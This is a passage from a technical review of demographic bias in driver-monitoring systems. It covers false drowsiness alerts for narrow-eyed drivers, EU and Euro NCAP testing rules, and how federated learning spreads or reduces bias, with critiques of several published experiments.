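- With loss weighting, MCGaze no longer differed significantly between Asian and Caucasian people on Gaze360, but its errors for them rose from about 11 and 10 degrees to more than 18.

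Akgül and colleagues suggest that such methods correct the number of images but not their quality. If low contrast or poor lighting makes the eyes hard to see in one group's images, giving those images more weight may only teach the model to fit noise.

### Narrow eyes and false alarms

Public audits that give error rates by group for commercial systems are hard to find, but drivers with narrow eyes have complained about several systems. In July 2022, a Chinese driver wrote that an XPeng car kept warning of sleepiness or distraction: "My eyes are small but I'm not falling asleep at the wheel", according to Shine's *Small eyes do not mean I am a bad driver!* The errors also lowered the driver's driving score, according to Carscoops' *Some Cars Driver Monitoring Systems Think Chinese Drivers Are Asleep* (2022).

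The problem affected more than one company. The car commentator Chang Yan described similar false warnings in cars from General Motors, Voyah and NIO in Yicai Global's *Driver Monitoring Systems Need to Be Optimized to Detect Small Eyes*. The Voyah blew cold air at Chang's face in winter to prevent sleep. NIO set up a working group on the issue, according to Notebookcheck's *Small-eyed electric car drivers suffer safety score deductions*. A later complaint concerned Xiaomi's SU7. These reports show that the error occurs in cars on sale, but not how often it occurs or whether software updates have fixed it.

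A likely cause is a fixed threshold for how far the eyes are open. ITC.ua's *Eyes too narrow Xiaomi SU7 constantly woke a Chinese man* reports that most manufacturers use a single visual template for fatigue and that Chinese systems mainly count eyes as closed when the lids cover more than 80% of the pupil.

Suppose a simple system treats any eye opening below 5 mm as a sign of drowsiness. A driver whose eyes normally open 6 mm would trigger it by narrowing them by just over a sixth, as people do in bright sun. A driver whose eyes normally open 12 mm would have to narrow them by more than half, so a threshold that causes false alarms for the first driver can miss drowsiness in the second.

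A better system would compare the eye opening with the driver's own normal opening. If it reacted at half the normal value, the thresholds would be 3 mm and 6 mm. The system would need time to learn the normal opening, and if the driver were already tired then, it could mistake drooping lids for normal.

### Other physical causes

Glasses can hide a driver's eyelids behind thick rims or reflections. Whether sunglasses hide the eyes depends on how much light they let through at the wavelength the camera uses, so lenses that look black to people may be clear to an infrared camera. A system that can't detect the eyes at all will probably miss drowsiness, and one that mistakes a rim for an eyelid could raise a false alarm.

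**Facial hair and face coverings.** A beard can hide the outline of the mouth and jaw, and a mask hides the mouth completely. A detector that relies on yawns, like the one Mujtaba and colleagues built, would then miss them. One that relies on the eyes should be less affected if it can still find the face.

Seat height and the driver's body change the angle from which the camera sees the eyes. A flat opening 6 mm high appears about 5.2 mm high when seen from 30 degrees above or below. A driver with narrow eyes and an unusual seating position could therefore get false alarms that neither would cause alone.

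Dim light and shadow reduce the contrast between the eye, the eyelid and the surrounding skin, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of skin tone. *TrustSkin* (2025) notes that lighting, the sensor and the person doing the labelling all affect skin-tone labels, so a face in shadow may get a darker label. Grzelak and Brandao counted 24 men with significant facial hair, shade over the eyes or dark skin as one group, so their audit can't show which of the three caused errors. Researchers could separate these factors by filming the same people under fixed lighting and then changing one thing at a time, much as Kim and colleagues did with phones.

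Results from colour images may overstate the effect of skin tone in cars that use infrared cameras, because melanin absorbs much less near-infrared than visible light.

A model has less chance to learn features that are rare in its training data, but a small share does not always mean poor results. Women were 9 of the 60 people in Grzelak and Brandao's audit, yet accuracy was highest for them. An ethnic label is also no substitute for measuring the feature that causes the error. Accuracy was the same for East Asian and Caucasian participants in that test, but this is little evidence of how accurate the model would be for a driver with a 6 mm eyelid opening.

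### What EU rules require

The EU's drowsiness rule requires systems to analyse how the car is being driven, so it is less relevant to monitoring faces than it may seem. The European Commission requires test participants to match "the targeted demography for the vehicle", but its only example is people with a valid licence to drive it. The manufacturer must report the participants' demographics and explain and justify how it selected them. It must also supply each participant's data so that assessors can look for statistical anomalies. The rule does not require a particular range of ages, skin tones or eye shapes, or results by group.

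The distraction rule directly concerns the driver's gaze. Its spot check can use a single driver, whose eyes must by default be within 5 cm vertically and 10 cm lengthways of the car's standard eye position. Very short or tall drivers may fall outside this range. The European Commission also lets the system delay a warning by up to 1.5 seconds when something about the driver, the car or the surroundings affects it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 21 metres in that time. If the system temporarily can't see enough of the driver's face, the manufacturer may explain this limitation in writing instead of showing a warning in the car.

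### What Euro NCAP requires

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, is more specific about drivers. Its ratings are voluntary, but to earn points for driver monitoring, a carmaker must show that the system works across the ranges in the *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). The numbers of people in the table are suggestions for distraction tests from Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025). One person can count in several rows.

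| Attribute | Required range | Suggested number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 | 3 aged 18–30, 3 aged 31–55, 2 over 55 |
| Sex | Female and male | 3 women, 3 men |
| Height | Small woman (5th percentile) to large man (95th percentile) | 1 very short, 8 in between, 1 very tall |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick types 1 to 6, or another suitable scale | 2 each for types 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 |
| Eyelid opening | 6 to 12 mm | 1 each for 6–8 mm, 8–10 mm and over 10 mm |

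The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types. *TrustSkin* calls it biased towards lighter skin and unsuitable for comparing fairness, so it is useful to have another scale available.

The system must also work with clear glasses, protective face masks, and facial hair under 2 cm or over 15 cm long. It is allowed to stop working when the driver has very dark sunglasses, a hat, a fringe over the eyes or thick eyelash make-up, provided it alerts the driver within ten seconds. The list does not include headscarves, face veils, or lenses that let through between 15% and 70% of the light.

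The protocol requires the system to be "functional" for each kind of driver but sets no detection rate for each, so the system need not perform equally well for all of them. According to the guidance, detection rates should be averaged over all test subjects, and the suggested values are not pass marks. If a system detected 90% of long glances away from the road for nine people and none for the tenth, its average would be 81%, above the suggested 80% for most such glances.

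An average can also hide frequent false alarms for some drivers. The guidance suggests at most one false drowsiness alert every two hours, averaged over all driving. If three people drove for equally long and only the one with narrow eyes got false alerts, that driver could get one every 40 minutes and the system would still meet the target. The guidance doesn't suggest a number of test subjects for drowsiness detection itself.

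Euro NCAP's laboratories check some of the manufacturer's claims themselves. Under the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver within the required ranges wears a randomly chosen accessory, such as a cap, dark sunglasses or a mask. The laboratory also drives the car on public roads and records unjustified warnings, including drowsiness warnings when the driver feels alert. Euro NCAP can withhold points for serious cases. However, a laboratory whose test driver has wide eyes is unlikely to find the fault that XPeng's customer reported.

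## How bias against a demographic group spreads between clients

When clients train a model together, a bias against one demographic group can spread from a few clients to all of them. Joint training can also dilute such a bias. The evidence comes mostly from census data, with some from photographs of faces and skin. None of the studies below involved drivers.

### Fifty-one clients with census data

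Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, divided US census records among 51 clients, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. Each client had 1,000 people's records for training and 2,000 for testing. Small neural networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job. The researchers also trained a network to predict from photographs whether celebrities were young, and divided these photographs among clients at random.

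For each task, they compared standalone models, a centralised model trained on all the data, and a federated model trained with FedAvg. Every client took part in every round, so uneven participation did not affect the results. The table shows the equalised odds gap on each client's test data, averaged over clients.

| Task | Groups | Standalone | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
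| Income | Race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance | Sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance | Race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment | Sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment | Race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from a photograph | Sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

In the income task, federated training raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% but widened the gap between the sexes by about a third. More than half of this increase also appeared in the centralised model, so that part came from combining the states' data, not from averaging models. The cause of the rest is less certain, because the centralised gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.030. The results on photographs are better evidence that FedAvg itself can add bias, because the centralised model had almost the same gap as the standalone models and the federated model had a clearly larger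 one.

In the health insurance and employment tasks, federated training narrowed every gap, so bias does not always spread. The mix of people was similar from state to state in these two datasets and less similar in the income data, which may explain the difference. *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also attributes bias in federated models to differences between clients' data. But such differences can't be the whole explanation, since the gap widened for photographs that Chang and Shokri had divided at random.

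The racial gaps look very large partly because the measure takes the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups, and some states probably had only a handful of test subjects from the smallest groups. Lum and colleagues found that small samples make such measures too high on average.

Methods that correct for client drift did not solve the problem. With FedProx and FedNova, the income gap between the sexes stayed at about 0.20. SCAFFOLD halved it to 0.099 but was less accurate (69.5%) than the standalone models. In another test, on skin lesion images from four medical centres, FedAvg widened the accuracy gap between the sexes at every centre, in one case from 6 to 13 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy at all four, so the gaps may have widened simply because the model trained badly.

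### How a few numbers can carry bias

Federation tended to give a fairer model to the clients whose standalone models were most biased and a less fair one to those whose models were least biased. Some of this pattern is inevitable because all clients receive the same model. If that model had a fairness gap of 0.20 on every client's data, the gap would shrink for a client that started at 0.30 and grow for one that started at 0.10, whatever had caused it.

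Chang and Shokri therefore also measured each client's influence on the others. In every round, they left one client's update out of the average, recorded how much the other clients' gaps changed, and added up these changes over training. Updates from more biased clients tended to widen other clients' gaps, while updates from less biased clients tended to narrow them. Because this test treats each round separately, it can't show what would have happened if a biased client had never joined. Every later round would then have started from a different model.

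Their explanation is that the bias travels in a small part of the model. Sex was one of the inputs to the income network, and 104 of its 1,792 adjustable numbers acted directly on it. The larger these numbers are, the more the prediction depends on sex. They propose the following sequence:

1. A client whose data link sex closely to income trains its copy of the model, and the 104 numbers grow relative to the others. At a less biased client, they shrink.
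2. After averaging, the less biased client gets back a model that depends more on sex than the one it sent.
3. The same thing happens in the next round, so averaging keeps undoing the less biased client's correction.

Measurements during training fit this account. Training on the most biased client increased both the 104 numbers and the gap, while training on the least biased client reduced both. Averaging reversed part of each change.

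Chang and Shokri then rescaled all 104 parameters directly in the trained model. Multiplying them by 0.1 reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 increased the gap to 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and reduced accuracy to 67%. Rescaling other parameters in the same layer had little effect on the gap.

Because this is an intervention, it supports the causal claim that most of the finished model's gap depends on these 104 numbers. It doesn't show how the numbers became so large. The same intervention might have much the same effect on a centralised model that used sex as an input. To show that biased clients were responsible, researchers would have to retrain the federation without those clients, or prevent them from changing the numbers, and check whether the gap narrowed for everyone else.

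It is also unclear where the bias would be in a driver-monitoring model. A camera image has no separate input for sex, and many parts of the network can pick up related features, such as a beard or make-up. Chang and Shokri leave models without such an input to future work.

### FairFed: changing how much each client counts

Since averaging can spread bias, one remedy is to change the weights in the average. In *FairFed*, each client first reduces bias in its own training with a method of its choice. A common choice is reweighting, which gives more weight to rare combinations of group and label, such as drowsy women if a client has few of them. For drowsiness warnings, each round would then continue as follows:

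1. Each client calculates its local gap $D_k$, the share of women's drowsy episodes that the global model catches minus the share of men's.
2. The server calculates the same gap over all clients, $D$, and sends it to them.
3. Each client calculates the distance between the two, $\Delta_k=|D-D_k|$.
4. Clients with a smaller distance than average gain weight and the others lose it: $$\omega_k\leftarrow\omega_k-\beta\Bigl(\Delta_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\Bigr)$$
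5. The server rescales the weights to add up to one and averages the clients' models with them.

The weights start in proportion to each client's amount of data, and $\beta$ sets how fast they change. *Fairis* (2026) uses a simpler rule, with weights proportional to a constant $\eta$ minus the size of the client's gap. The table compares the two rules for three invented taxi firms of equal size, with a global gap of −0.10, $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.3$.

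| Firm | Local gap | Distance from global gap | Weight after one round of FairFed | Weight under Fairis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| C | −0.26 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Firm B treats women and men equally, yet it loses a little weight under FairFed, while firm A gains weight because its gap matches the federation's. FairFed gives more weight to typical clients and relies on their own corrections to narrow the gap. Its formula also sets no lower limit on weights, so firm C's weight would be negative after five rounds if the gaps stayed the same.

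Fairis favours the fairest client and limits the influence of highly biased ones, as long as clients report their gaps honestly. This does not guarantee a fairer model, because the remaining clients' data must also contain enough information about how to treat the groups equally. Both rules reduce firm C's weight, which also reduces the influence of data from the women there, even though they are the ones the system misses most often relative to their male colleagues.

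FairFed's main experiments artificially divided two standard datasets among clients. One, Adult, contains census records used to predict high incomes, with sex as the sensitive attribute. When the mix of women and men differed most between clients, FedAvg had a gap of −0.174. FairFed with reweighting reduced it to −0.017, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. The best local correction without FairFed left a gap of 0.052. When clients had similar mixes, FairFed with reweighting was no better than the best local correction.

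The benefit was much smaller with real differences between clients. Across the 51 regions of the census data, FedAvg had a gap of −0.062 between white and non-white people. Local reweighting alone widened the gap to −0.066, while FairFed narrowed it to −0.050, about a fifth smaller than with FedAvg.

The last test is the closest to driver monitoring because its model inferred a person's state from sensor data. The three clients were groups of hospital staff (day nurses, night nurses and nursing assistants), and the model used data from wearable devices to predict whether someone was more stressed than usual. FairFed narrowed the gap between the sexes from −0.199 to 0.004. But its accuracy was only 55.6%, and a model that always predicted "not stressed" would have been right about 53% of the time with a gap of zero.

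### FedGFT: a penalty on the global gap

Wang, Lee and colleagues leave the weights alone and change what clients minimise. Their method, FedGFT, adds a penalty on the global gap to the average loss. In the version they recommend, the objective is

$$f(w)+\lambda D^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. No client can calculate $D$ alone, but it is a sum of contributions that each client can calculate:

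$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{a_k}{b}-\frac{c_k}{d}\right)$$

Here $a_k$ is the number of women's drowsy episodes that the system catches at client $k$, and $b$ is the number of women's drowsy episodes across the federation. For men, the corresponding numbers are $c_k$ and $d$. In the earlier example of two taxi firms that were fair individually but unfair when combined, the firm with good cameras contributes 90/1,000 − 810/1,000 = −0.72. The other contributes 450/1,000 − 50/1,000 = 0.40. The sum is −0.32, although both local gaps are zero.

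In the procedure that Outshift, a division of the technology company Cisco, describes, a round differs from one of FedAvg in two steps:

1. During local training, each client adds to its usual loss a term proportional to $D\,(a_k/b-c_k/d)$, using the value of $D$ from the previous round. Since training needs smooth quantities, a prediction of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a warning.
2. After averaging the copies, the server recalculates $D$ from the clients' contributions for use in the next round.

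When $D$ is −0.32, the extra term falls if a client catches more of the women's episodes or fewer of the men's. The usual loss rises when the client misses more of the men's episodes, but a strong penalty could still narrow the gap by making detection worse for men.

Wang, Lee and colleagues tested FedGFT with ten clients on three datasets. The models predicted high income in Adult, reoffending in records of criminal defendants (COMPAS) and smiling in photographs of celebrities (CelebA). The groups were white and non-white people in Adult, and women and men in the other two. The table shows accuracy, followed by the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, for the most uneven of three ways of dividing the data.

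| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.8%, gap 5.2 | 57.4%, gap 3.9 | 91.4%, gap 7.5 |
| Local reweighting | 79.2%, gap 5.2 | 57.4%, gap 2.9 | 91.9%, gap 1.3 |
| FairFed | 67.9%, gap 1.8 | 57.4%, gap 9.0 | 91.7%, gap 7.7 |
| FedGFT | 80.0%, gap 0.9 | 56.7%, gap 1.3 | 88.9%, gap 1.7 |

FedGFT had the smallest gap in the two tests with written records. On faces, which are more relevant to driver monitoring, local reweighting had about the same gap as FedGFT and was three percentage points more accurate. FairFed did far worse here than in the paper that introduced it. Its accuracy on Adult varied widely between runs, and it more than doubled the gap on COMPAS. The two studies used different settings, and each method did best in its own study, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either.

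### What clients have to report

These methods work only if each client has a group label for each of its examples. In FairFed, clients first report how many positive examples they have from each group. For drowsiness warnings, these are the numbers of drowsy episodes among women and among men. In every round, clients report their contribution to the global gap, their accuracy and the distance $\Delta_k$. FairFed collects all of these by secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum over clients. FedGFT needs the same totals and contributions.

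*Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) presents FedMinMax, a method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. It requires each client to send the server its average loss for every group in its data.

Summing matters most for cars with one driver. Such a car's contribution to $D$ is zero or positive if the driver is a woman and zero or negative if the driver is a man, so anyone who saw it could usually tell the driver's sex.

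### Several attributes and conflicting aims

FairFed and FedGFT were designed for one attribute with two groups. Chang and Shokri found that reducing bias on one attribute may not reduce it on another. When clients reweighted their income data by sex, the gap between the sexes fell from 0.198 to 0.045, but the racial gap stayed at about 0.52. When they reweighted by race, the racial gap fell from 0.514 to 0.367 and the gap between the sexes hardly changed. Chang and Shokri suggest that correcting for sex may worsen racial bias, but the increase they cite, from 0.514 to 0.521, is well within the variation between runs.

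A model can perform equally well across sexes and across skin tones but still perform worse for some combinations of the two. Suppose a system detects 90% of drowsy episodes for light-skinned women and dark-skinned men, but 50% for dark-skinned women and light-skinned men. If the four groups are the same size, it detects 70% for each sex and each skin tone. FedMinMax can treat every combination as its own group, though each group then has fewer examples.

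Clients can also disagree about which gap to reduce. In *Benefits of the Federation*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) removed records from the census data of 20 states so that ten clients were biased mainly by sex and ten mainly by marital status. They then trained federations to reduce one of the two gaps, using local reweighting, FedMinMax or a penalty on the gap. The models did not receive sex, marital status or race as inputs. They measured demographic parity, which is common for income but a poor measure for safety warnings.

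Compared with training an ordinary model alone, the clients most biased on the chosen attribute gained most from the federation. Those with the other kind of bias often ended up with a wider gap than if they had trained alone. When clients corrected their standalone models for their own bias, most got a fairer model that way than from the federation, although the federation improved accuracy for more of them.

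A mismatch of aims sometimes helped, however. Reducing bias by marital status often narrowed both gaps more than reducing bias by sex did. With the penalty method, clients biased by sex gained more from the federation that targeted marital status, and vice versa. Corbucci and colleagues suspect this reflects how the two attributes were related in their data, but did not test it.

Training two separate federations, one for each aim, narrowed the gaps on both attributes but slightly reduced accuracy. A fleet operator would have to know and disclose its own bias to join the right federation, and the server would have to train two models.

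*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that clients with opposite biases on a single attribute can also send conflicting updates, which may leave the global model more biased than any client's own model. Averaging might instead cancel these biases, so the direction of the effect has to be measured in each case.

Several newer methods handle more than one requirement at a time:

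- *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) balances several attributes while clients train only small parts of a large image-and-text model.
- *FedFACT* (2025) covers several attributes and more than two classes, and can limit gaps both within clients and overall.
- Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, estimate the smallest loss of accuracy that allows a model to meet chosen limits on both kinds of gap. They train with FedAvg first and then adjust the decision rule for each group at each client.

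The third approach would be hard to use for drowsiness warnings because the car would need to know the driver's group before deciding whether to warn. *pFedFair* (2025) argues that a single global model may be the wrong choice when every client must satisfy demographic parity, even if the relation between inputs and labels is the same across clients.

### Cars with one driver

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, provide a way to see what follows from the lack of a local gap in a car with one driver. They measure disparity by mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Z$ is the person's group, $\hat Y$ the prediction and $S$ the client, then

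$$\text{global disparity}=I(Z;\hat Y)=\text{unique}+\text{redundant}$$

$$\text{local disparity}=I(Z;\hat Y\mid S)=\text{unique}+\text{masked}$$

Unique disparity is bias that shows up both within clients and overall. Redundant disparity shows up only overall, as with the taxi firms that were each fair on their own, and masked disparity shows up only within clients, as in the opposite example. None of the three can be negative.

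When each car has only one driver, the car determines the driver's group, so the prediction adds no information about the group. Local disparity is therefore zero, as are its unique and masked parts. All of the global disparity is redundant, the kind that Hamman and Dutta show local corrections can't be relied on to remove.

Local reweighting balances groups within a client, so it leaves every example's weight unchanged when a client has only one group. For clients without a local gap, FairFed replaces $\Delta_k$ with the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy. If overall accuracy were 90%, a car with 70% accuracy would have a $\Delta_k$ of 0.20, and FairFed would probably reduce its weight. In a fleet of one-driver cars, FairFed would therefore reduce the influence of the drivers whom the model serves worst, and its weights would no longer depend on group gaps.

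In a car shared by a woman and a man, the local gap between them can be measured, but only from a few drowsy episodes. If each driver had ten independent episodes and the system missed 20% of them on average, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so FairFed and Fairis would weight cars largely by chance.

FedGFT avoids this problem because it needs only the global gap. Wang, Lee and colleagues tested it on COMPAS with clients that each held data on only one sex. With a moderate penalty, it had a gap of 2.2 percentage points and an accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 0.4 points and 65.0% when clients had data on both sexes. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap to 0.5 points, but accuracy fell to 53%, little better than chance. If a drowsiness warning system trained with FedGFT caught fewer of women's episodes than men's, a car driven only by a man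 could reduce its penalty only by missing more of his.

FedMinMax lowers the loss of the worst-served group without rewarding worse results for other groups. Papadaki and colleagues tested it on image recognition with 40 clients, treating each class of image as a group. The worst group's loss was almost the same whether each client held all groups, some groups or only one. They also prove that if every group has at least one client whose data all come from that group, protecting the worst-served client also protects the worst-served group. A fleet of one-driver cars would meet this condition, which suggests that a carmaker could protect groups without recording anyone's sex or skin tone.

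But the proof assumes that a group's data has the same distribution at every client. Data from two women's cars can differ because of the camera, the seating position and the driver's eye shape. The system might work worst in the car of a man whose camera is faulty, and training that concentrated on his car could leave the system missing more women than men.

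## What federated driver-monitoring experiments have found

Several research groups have tried federated learning for driver monitoring, and many report average accuracies above 90%. Readers can tell little about fairness from such an average unless the experiment tested the model on drivers it was not trained on and reported how well it worked for each of them. Most of the experiments left out at least one of these steps.

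### High averages on familiar drivers

Lindskog and colleagues report one of the highest accuracies, 99.2%, for a model that sorted video frames into normal driving, talking and yawning. They randomly assigned 90% of 127,887 frames from YawDD to the training set and the rest to the test set. The 107 drivers supplied about 1,200 frames each on average, so practically every driver appeared in both sets. If the frames were consecutive, about 99% of the test frames also had an immediate neighbour in the training set, and neighbouring frames, recorded a fraction of a second apart, can be almost identical. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the model would do with a new driver.

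The 99.2% also came from a federation of only two clients. Accuracy was fairly stable up to 16 clients and fell slightly at 20 and 40. Lindskog and colleagues suspect that the clients' datasets had become too small, which is plausible because random assignment gave all clients a similar mix of drivers.

The clients in *SecureDrive-FL* are more realistic, since each holds the images of a few drivers. But each client splits its own images into training and validation sets, so the same drivers can appear in both. The reported spread in accuracy, less than 1.5 percentage points, is between repeated training runs, not between drivers.

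Gül, Singh and Naik (2026), in *MultiMental-IAS*, measured how much testing on familiar drivers can inflate accuracy. They recorded 23 people in a driving simulator in six states, including distracted, stressed and drowsy, and trained their models centrally. A video model trained on the first 70% of each recording was 86.7% accurate on the last 15%. On people left out of training, it was 30.8% accurate, compared with about 17% for guessing. Each recording showed one person in one state, so the model could do well on familiar people by recognising the recording, perhaps from clothes or lighting, without learning what drowsiness looks like. A model that used only the car's movements did worse on familiar people (52.1%) but better on new ones (40.8%).

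The fall might be smaller in a real system, because Gül and colleagues shrank the images to 48 by 48 pixels and participants partly acted the states. Still, their test on familiar people was stricter than a random split of frames, because it kept the training and test parts of each recording apart in time.

### FedTOP and its held-out drivers

In *Federated Transfer-Ordered-Personalized Learning for Driver Monitoring Application*, Yuan, Su and Wang (2023) criticised earlier federated studies for using artificial clients and for not testing on clients left out of training. One such study, by Doshi and Yilmaz, had federated results close to centralised ones, according to Li and colleagues' review of human sensing. Yuan, Su and Wang object that it divided the images among clients artificially.

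In their own experiment, each client was one driver. They used two image datasets. State Farm shows 26 drivers doing ten activities, with varying vehicles, seat positions and camera angles. Drive&Act shows 15 drivers doing 12 activities in one car, from one camera angle. They trained on 20 of the State Farm drivers and 12 of the Drive&Act drivers, and held out the rest.

Their method, FedTOP, builds on FedProx, which keeps the clients' copies close to the global model. It adds three steps:

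- **Transfer.** The network starts from weights learned on general photographs, and clients retrain only its last layers. This cuts communication by 37%.
- **Ordering.** In each round, the server averages only the models with the lowest training loss: 15 of 20 on State Farm and 10 of 12 on Drive&Act.
- **Personalisation.** After the last round, each client trains the global model further on its own labelled images, going over them five times.

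The table shows accuracy with different combinations of these steps.

| Method | State Farm, training drivers | State Farm, held-out drivers | Drive&Act, training drivers | Drive&Act, held-out drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx alone | 54.63% | 16.44% | 73.18% | 23.96% |
| FedTOP without personalisation | 46.16% | 16.43% | 62.30% | 22.89% |
| FedTOP without ordering | 94.76% | 92.80% | 97.00% | 95.71% |
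| FedTOP without transfer | 97.69% | 96.37% | 98.07% | 97.97% |
| FedTOP | 94.65% | 92.32% | 97.04% | 95.96% |

With FedProx alone, the participation gap was 38 percentage points on State Farm and 49 on Drive&Act. For new State Farm drivers, the global model was not much better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time on State Farm and 8% on Drive&Act. Differences between people were enough to make the model fail on Drive&Act, where everyone sat in the same car, so different cars and cameras cannot explain the gap there. With only 12 drivers to learn from, the model may have relied more on individual bodies and clothes than on what people were doing.

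The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the held-out groups were so small. Training also lasted only ten rounds, and Yuan, Su and Wang found that the model needed more rounds on State Farm than on Drive&Act. Longer training might have helped the new drivers as well.

Personalisation accounts for FedTOP's whole improvement on held-out drivers, who took no part in the federated training. The global model is the same in both cases, but accuracy on State Farm is 92.32% with personalisation and 16.43% without it. Yuan, Su and Wang describe this as a 462% improvement over FedProx, but they are comparing a model that has trained on the driver's own labelled images with one that has not. Each held-out driver supplied 70% of their images for personalisation and 15% for the final test.

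A new owner's car would have no such labels. To provide them, the owner would have to be filmed texting, drinking and reaching behind the seat, and someone would have to label the images. The comparison also leaves out models trained on a single driver's images without federation. These might work about as well, since the network starts from weights learned elsewhere.

### When the server drops the drivers who fit worst

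On State Farm, the ordering step discards a quarter of the clients in every round. Yuan, Su and Wang intend it as a defence against clients that send faulty or malicious updates, which tend to have high losses. But a driver who sits unusually close to the wheel, or whose camera has an odd angle, can also have a high loss. The server receives only the loss, so it cannot distinguish such a driver from a faulty or malicious client. Yuan, Su and Wang acknowledge that their data contained no deliberately corrupted clients. The step could therefore remove only drivers whose images were hard to fit.

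q-FFL does the opposite, giving clients with high losses more weight. In the toy fleet, dropping the quarter of cars with the highest loss would remove every car with camera B if their losses were still higher after local training. Then $w$ would fall to 0, the same value as if those cars had never connected.

The results don't show who did worse. With personalisation, dropping clients lowered held-out accuracy on State Farm and raised it on Drive&Act, in both cases by less than half a percentage point, but personalisation can repair much of the damage to a global model. Without personalisation, accuracy for the training drivers was 8 to 11 points lower than with FedProx alone, though either transfer or ordering could have caused this. Yuan, Su and Wang observe that ordering made training less stable and the global model less general.

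They also plotted each client's accuracy, and one State Farm client stayed well below the rest. They suggest that this client's data and equipment differed so much that its best model was far from the global one. If the server had recorded how often it dropped each client, they could have checked whether ordering further reduced accuracy for clients like this one.

### FedADAS and accuracy across cars

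In FedADAS, Mujtaba and colleagues have cars share predictions instead of model weights. Before training, each car gives about a tenth of its images to a shared set, which the server sends to all the cars. This gives up some of the privacy that motivates federated learning. Each round then has four steps:

1. Each car trains its own model on its own images.
2. It applies the model to a random selection from the shared set and sends the server the resulting probabilities of "yawn" and "no yawn".
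3. The server averages the cars' probabilities for each image and returns the averages.
4. Each car trains its model to reproduce them.

Cars can therefore run different networks, and each sends only 0.02 MB per round. With FedAvg, the larger of the experiment's two networks would need 199.4 MB. There is no global model, so each car ends up with its own, which Mujtaba and colleagues tested on that car's data and on data from the other cars. FedAvg gives every car the same model, so it has one result per network.

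| Clients and camera | Network | FedAvg | FedADAS, own car | FedADAS, other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, dashboard | Small | 98.55% | 99.41% | 62.89% |
| | Large | 99.78% | 99.50% | 99.15% |
| 10, dashboard | Small | 97.83% | 98.31% | 69.06% |
| | Large | 98.88% | 99.78% | 98.09% |
| 25, dashboard | Small | 96.29% | 98.46% | 83.97% |
| | Large | 95.95% | 99.26% | 94.69% |
| 115, mirror | Small | 81.72% | 97.18% | 67.64% |
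| | Large | 76.35% | 98.23% | 77.58% |

FedADAS did better than FedAvg in seven of the eight comparisons on the car's own data, but worse in seven of the eight on other cars' data. The exception there was the large network in the mirror-camera test, where FedADAS was ahead by about one point. The gain of 21.88 points that Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise, from 76.35% to 98.23%, applies only to the car's own data. A model trained on one driver should do well on that driver, and the comparison includes neither standalone models nor personalised FedAvg models. It is therefore unclear how much sharing between cars contributed to the 98.23%.

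The figures for other cars are more relevant when a friend borrows the car, but they don't cover a driver from outside the federation, because every driver in the test belonged to it and had contributed images to the shared set. Mujtaba and colleagues write that each of the 115 clients had a distinct driver, but Lindskog and colleagues count only 107 drivers in YawDD, so some clients may have shared a driver.

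Accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 115 clients, but the camera position also changed, so the experiment can't show which change caused the fall. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that how representative the shared set is matters more than its size. Their setup gives little support for this, because the description suggests that all 115 cars used mirror cameras, in which case the shared images came from the same position as the cars' own.

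The accuracies in the mirror-camera test may also be worse than they look. Mujtaba and colleagues also trained the large network centrally, and it had an accuracy of 99.39% and an F1 score of 98.25%. The F1 score combines the share of yawns a model finds with the share of its "yawn" labels that are correct. Those two figures are consistent only if about 17% or fewer of the test frames showed yawns. If the mirror-camera test had a similar mix, a model that always answered "no yawn" would be right about 83% of the time, which is more accurate than FedAvg with either network and FedADAS across other cars.

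The small network, which suits cars with cheap computers, was about ten points less accurate across other cars than the large one, with both 25 and 115 clients. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the server averages probabilities. A model that gives an answer a 99% probability moves the average further than one that gives it 60%, so confident models have more influence even when they are wrong. The small network may then be unable to reproduce the averaged probabilities. The owner of a cheaper car could get a system that works for them but often fails for anyone else who drives it.

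### A federated model that hardly learned

Dautov and Husom (2024), in *Drowsiness Detection Using Federated Learning*, report a failure. They had 41,790 face images of 28 people, with each image labelled "drowsy" or "not drowsy". They made each person a client, with between 415 and 2,892 images per client. They used the same network and settings for centralised and federated training, and the server weighted clients by their number of images.

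Centralised training reached about 83% accuracy. The federated model reached 66% after the second round, then got worse, ending at 50% after the tenth. Its average score on accuracy, precision and recall was as low as 16% for some people, and scores differed between people by up to 80 percentage points.

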